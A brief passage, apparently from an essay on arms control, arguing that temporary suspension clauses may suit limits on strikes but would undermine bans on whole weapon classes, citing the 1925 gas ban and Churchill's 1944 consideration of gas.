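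The usual solution is to let governments suspend a commitment openly and temporarily. This is probably right for limits on strikes, but more doubtful for bans on whole classes of weapons. If the 1925 ban on gas had allowed any government to suspend it for three months on grounds of emergency, Churchill would have had a lawful way to use gas in July 1944, and his chiefs of staff would have had one fewer reason to refuse him.
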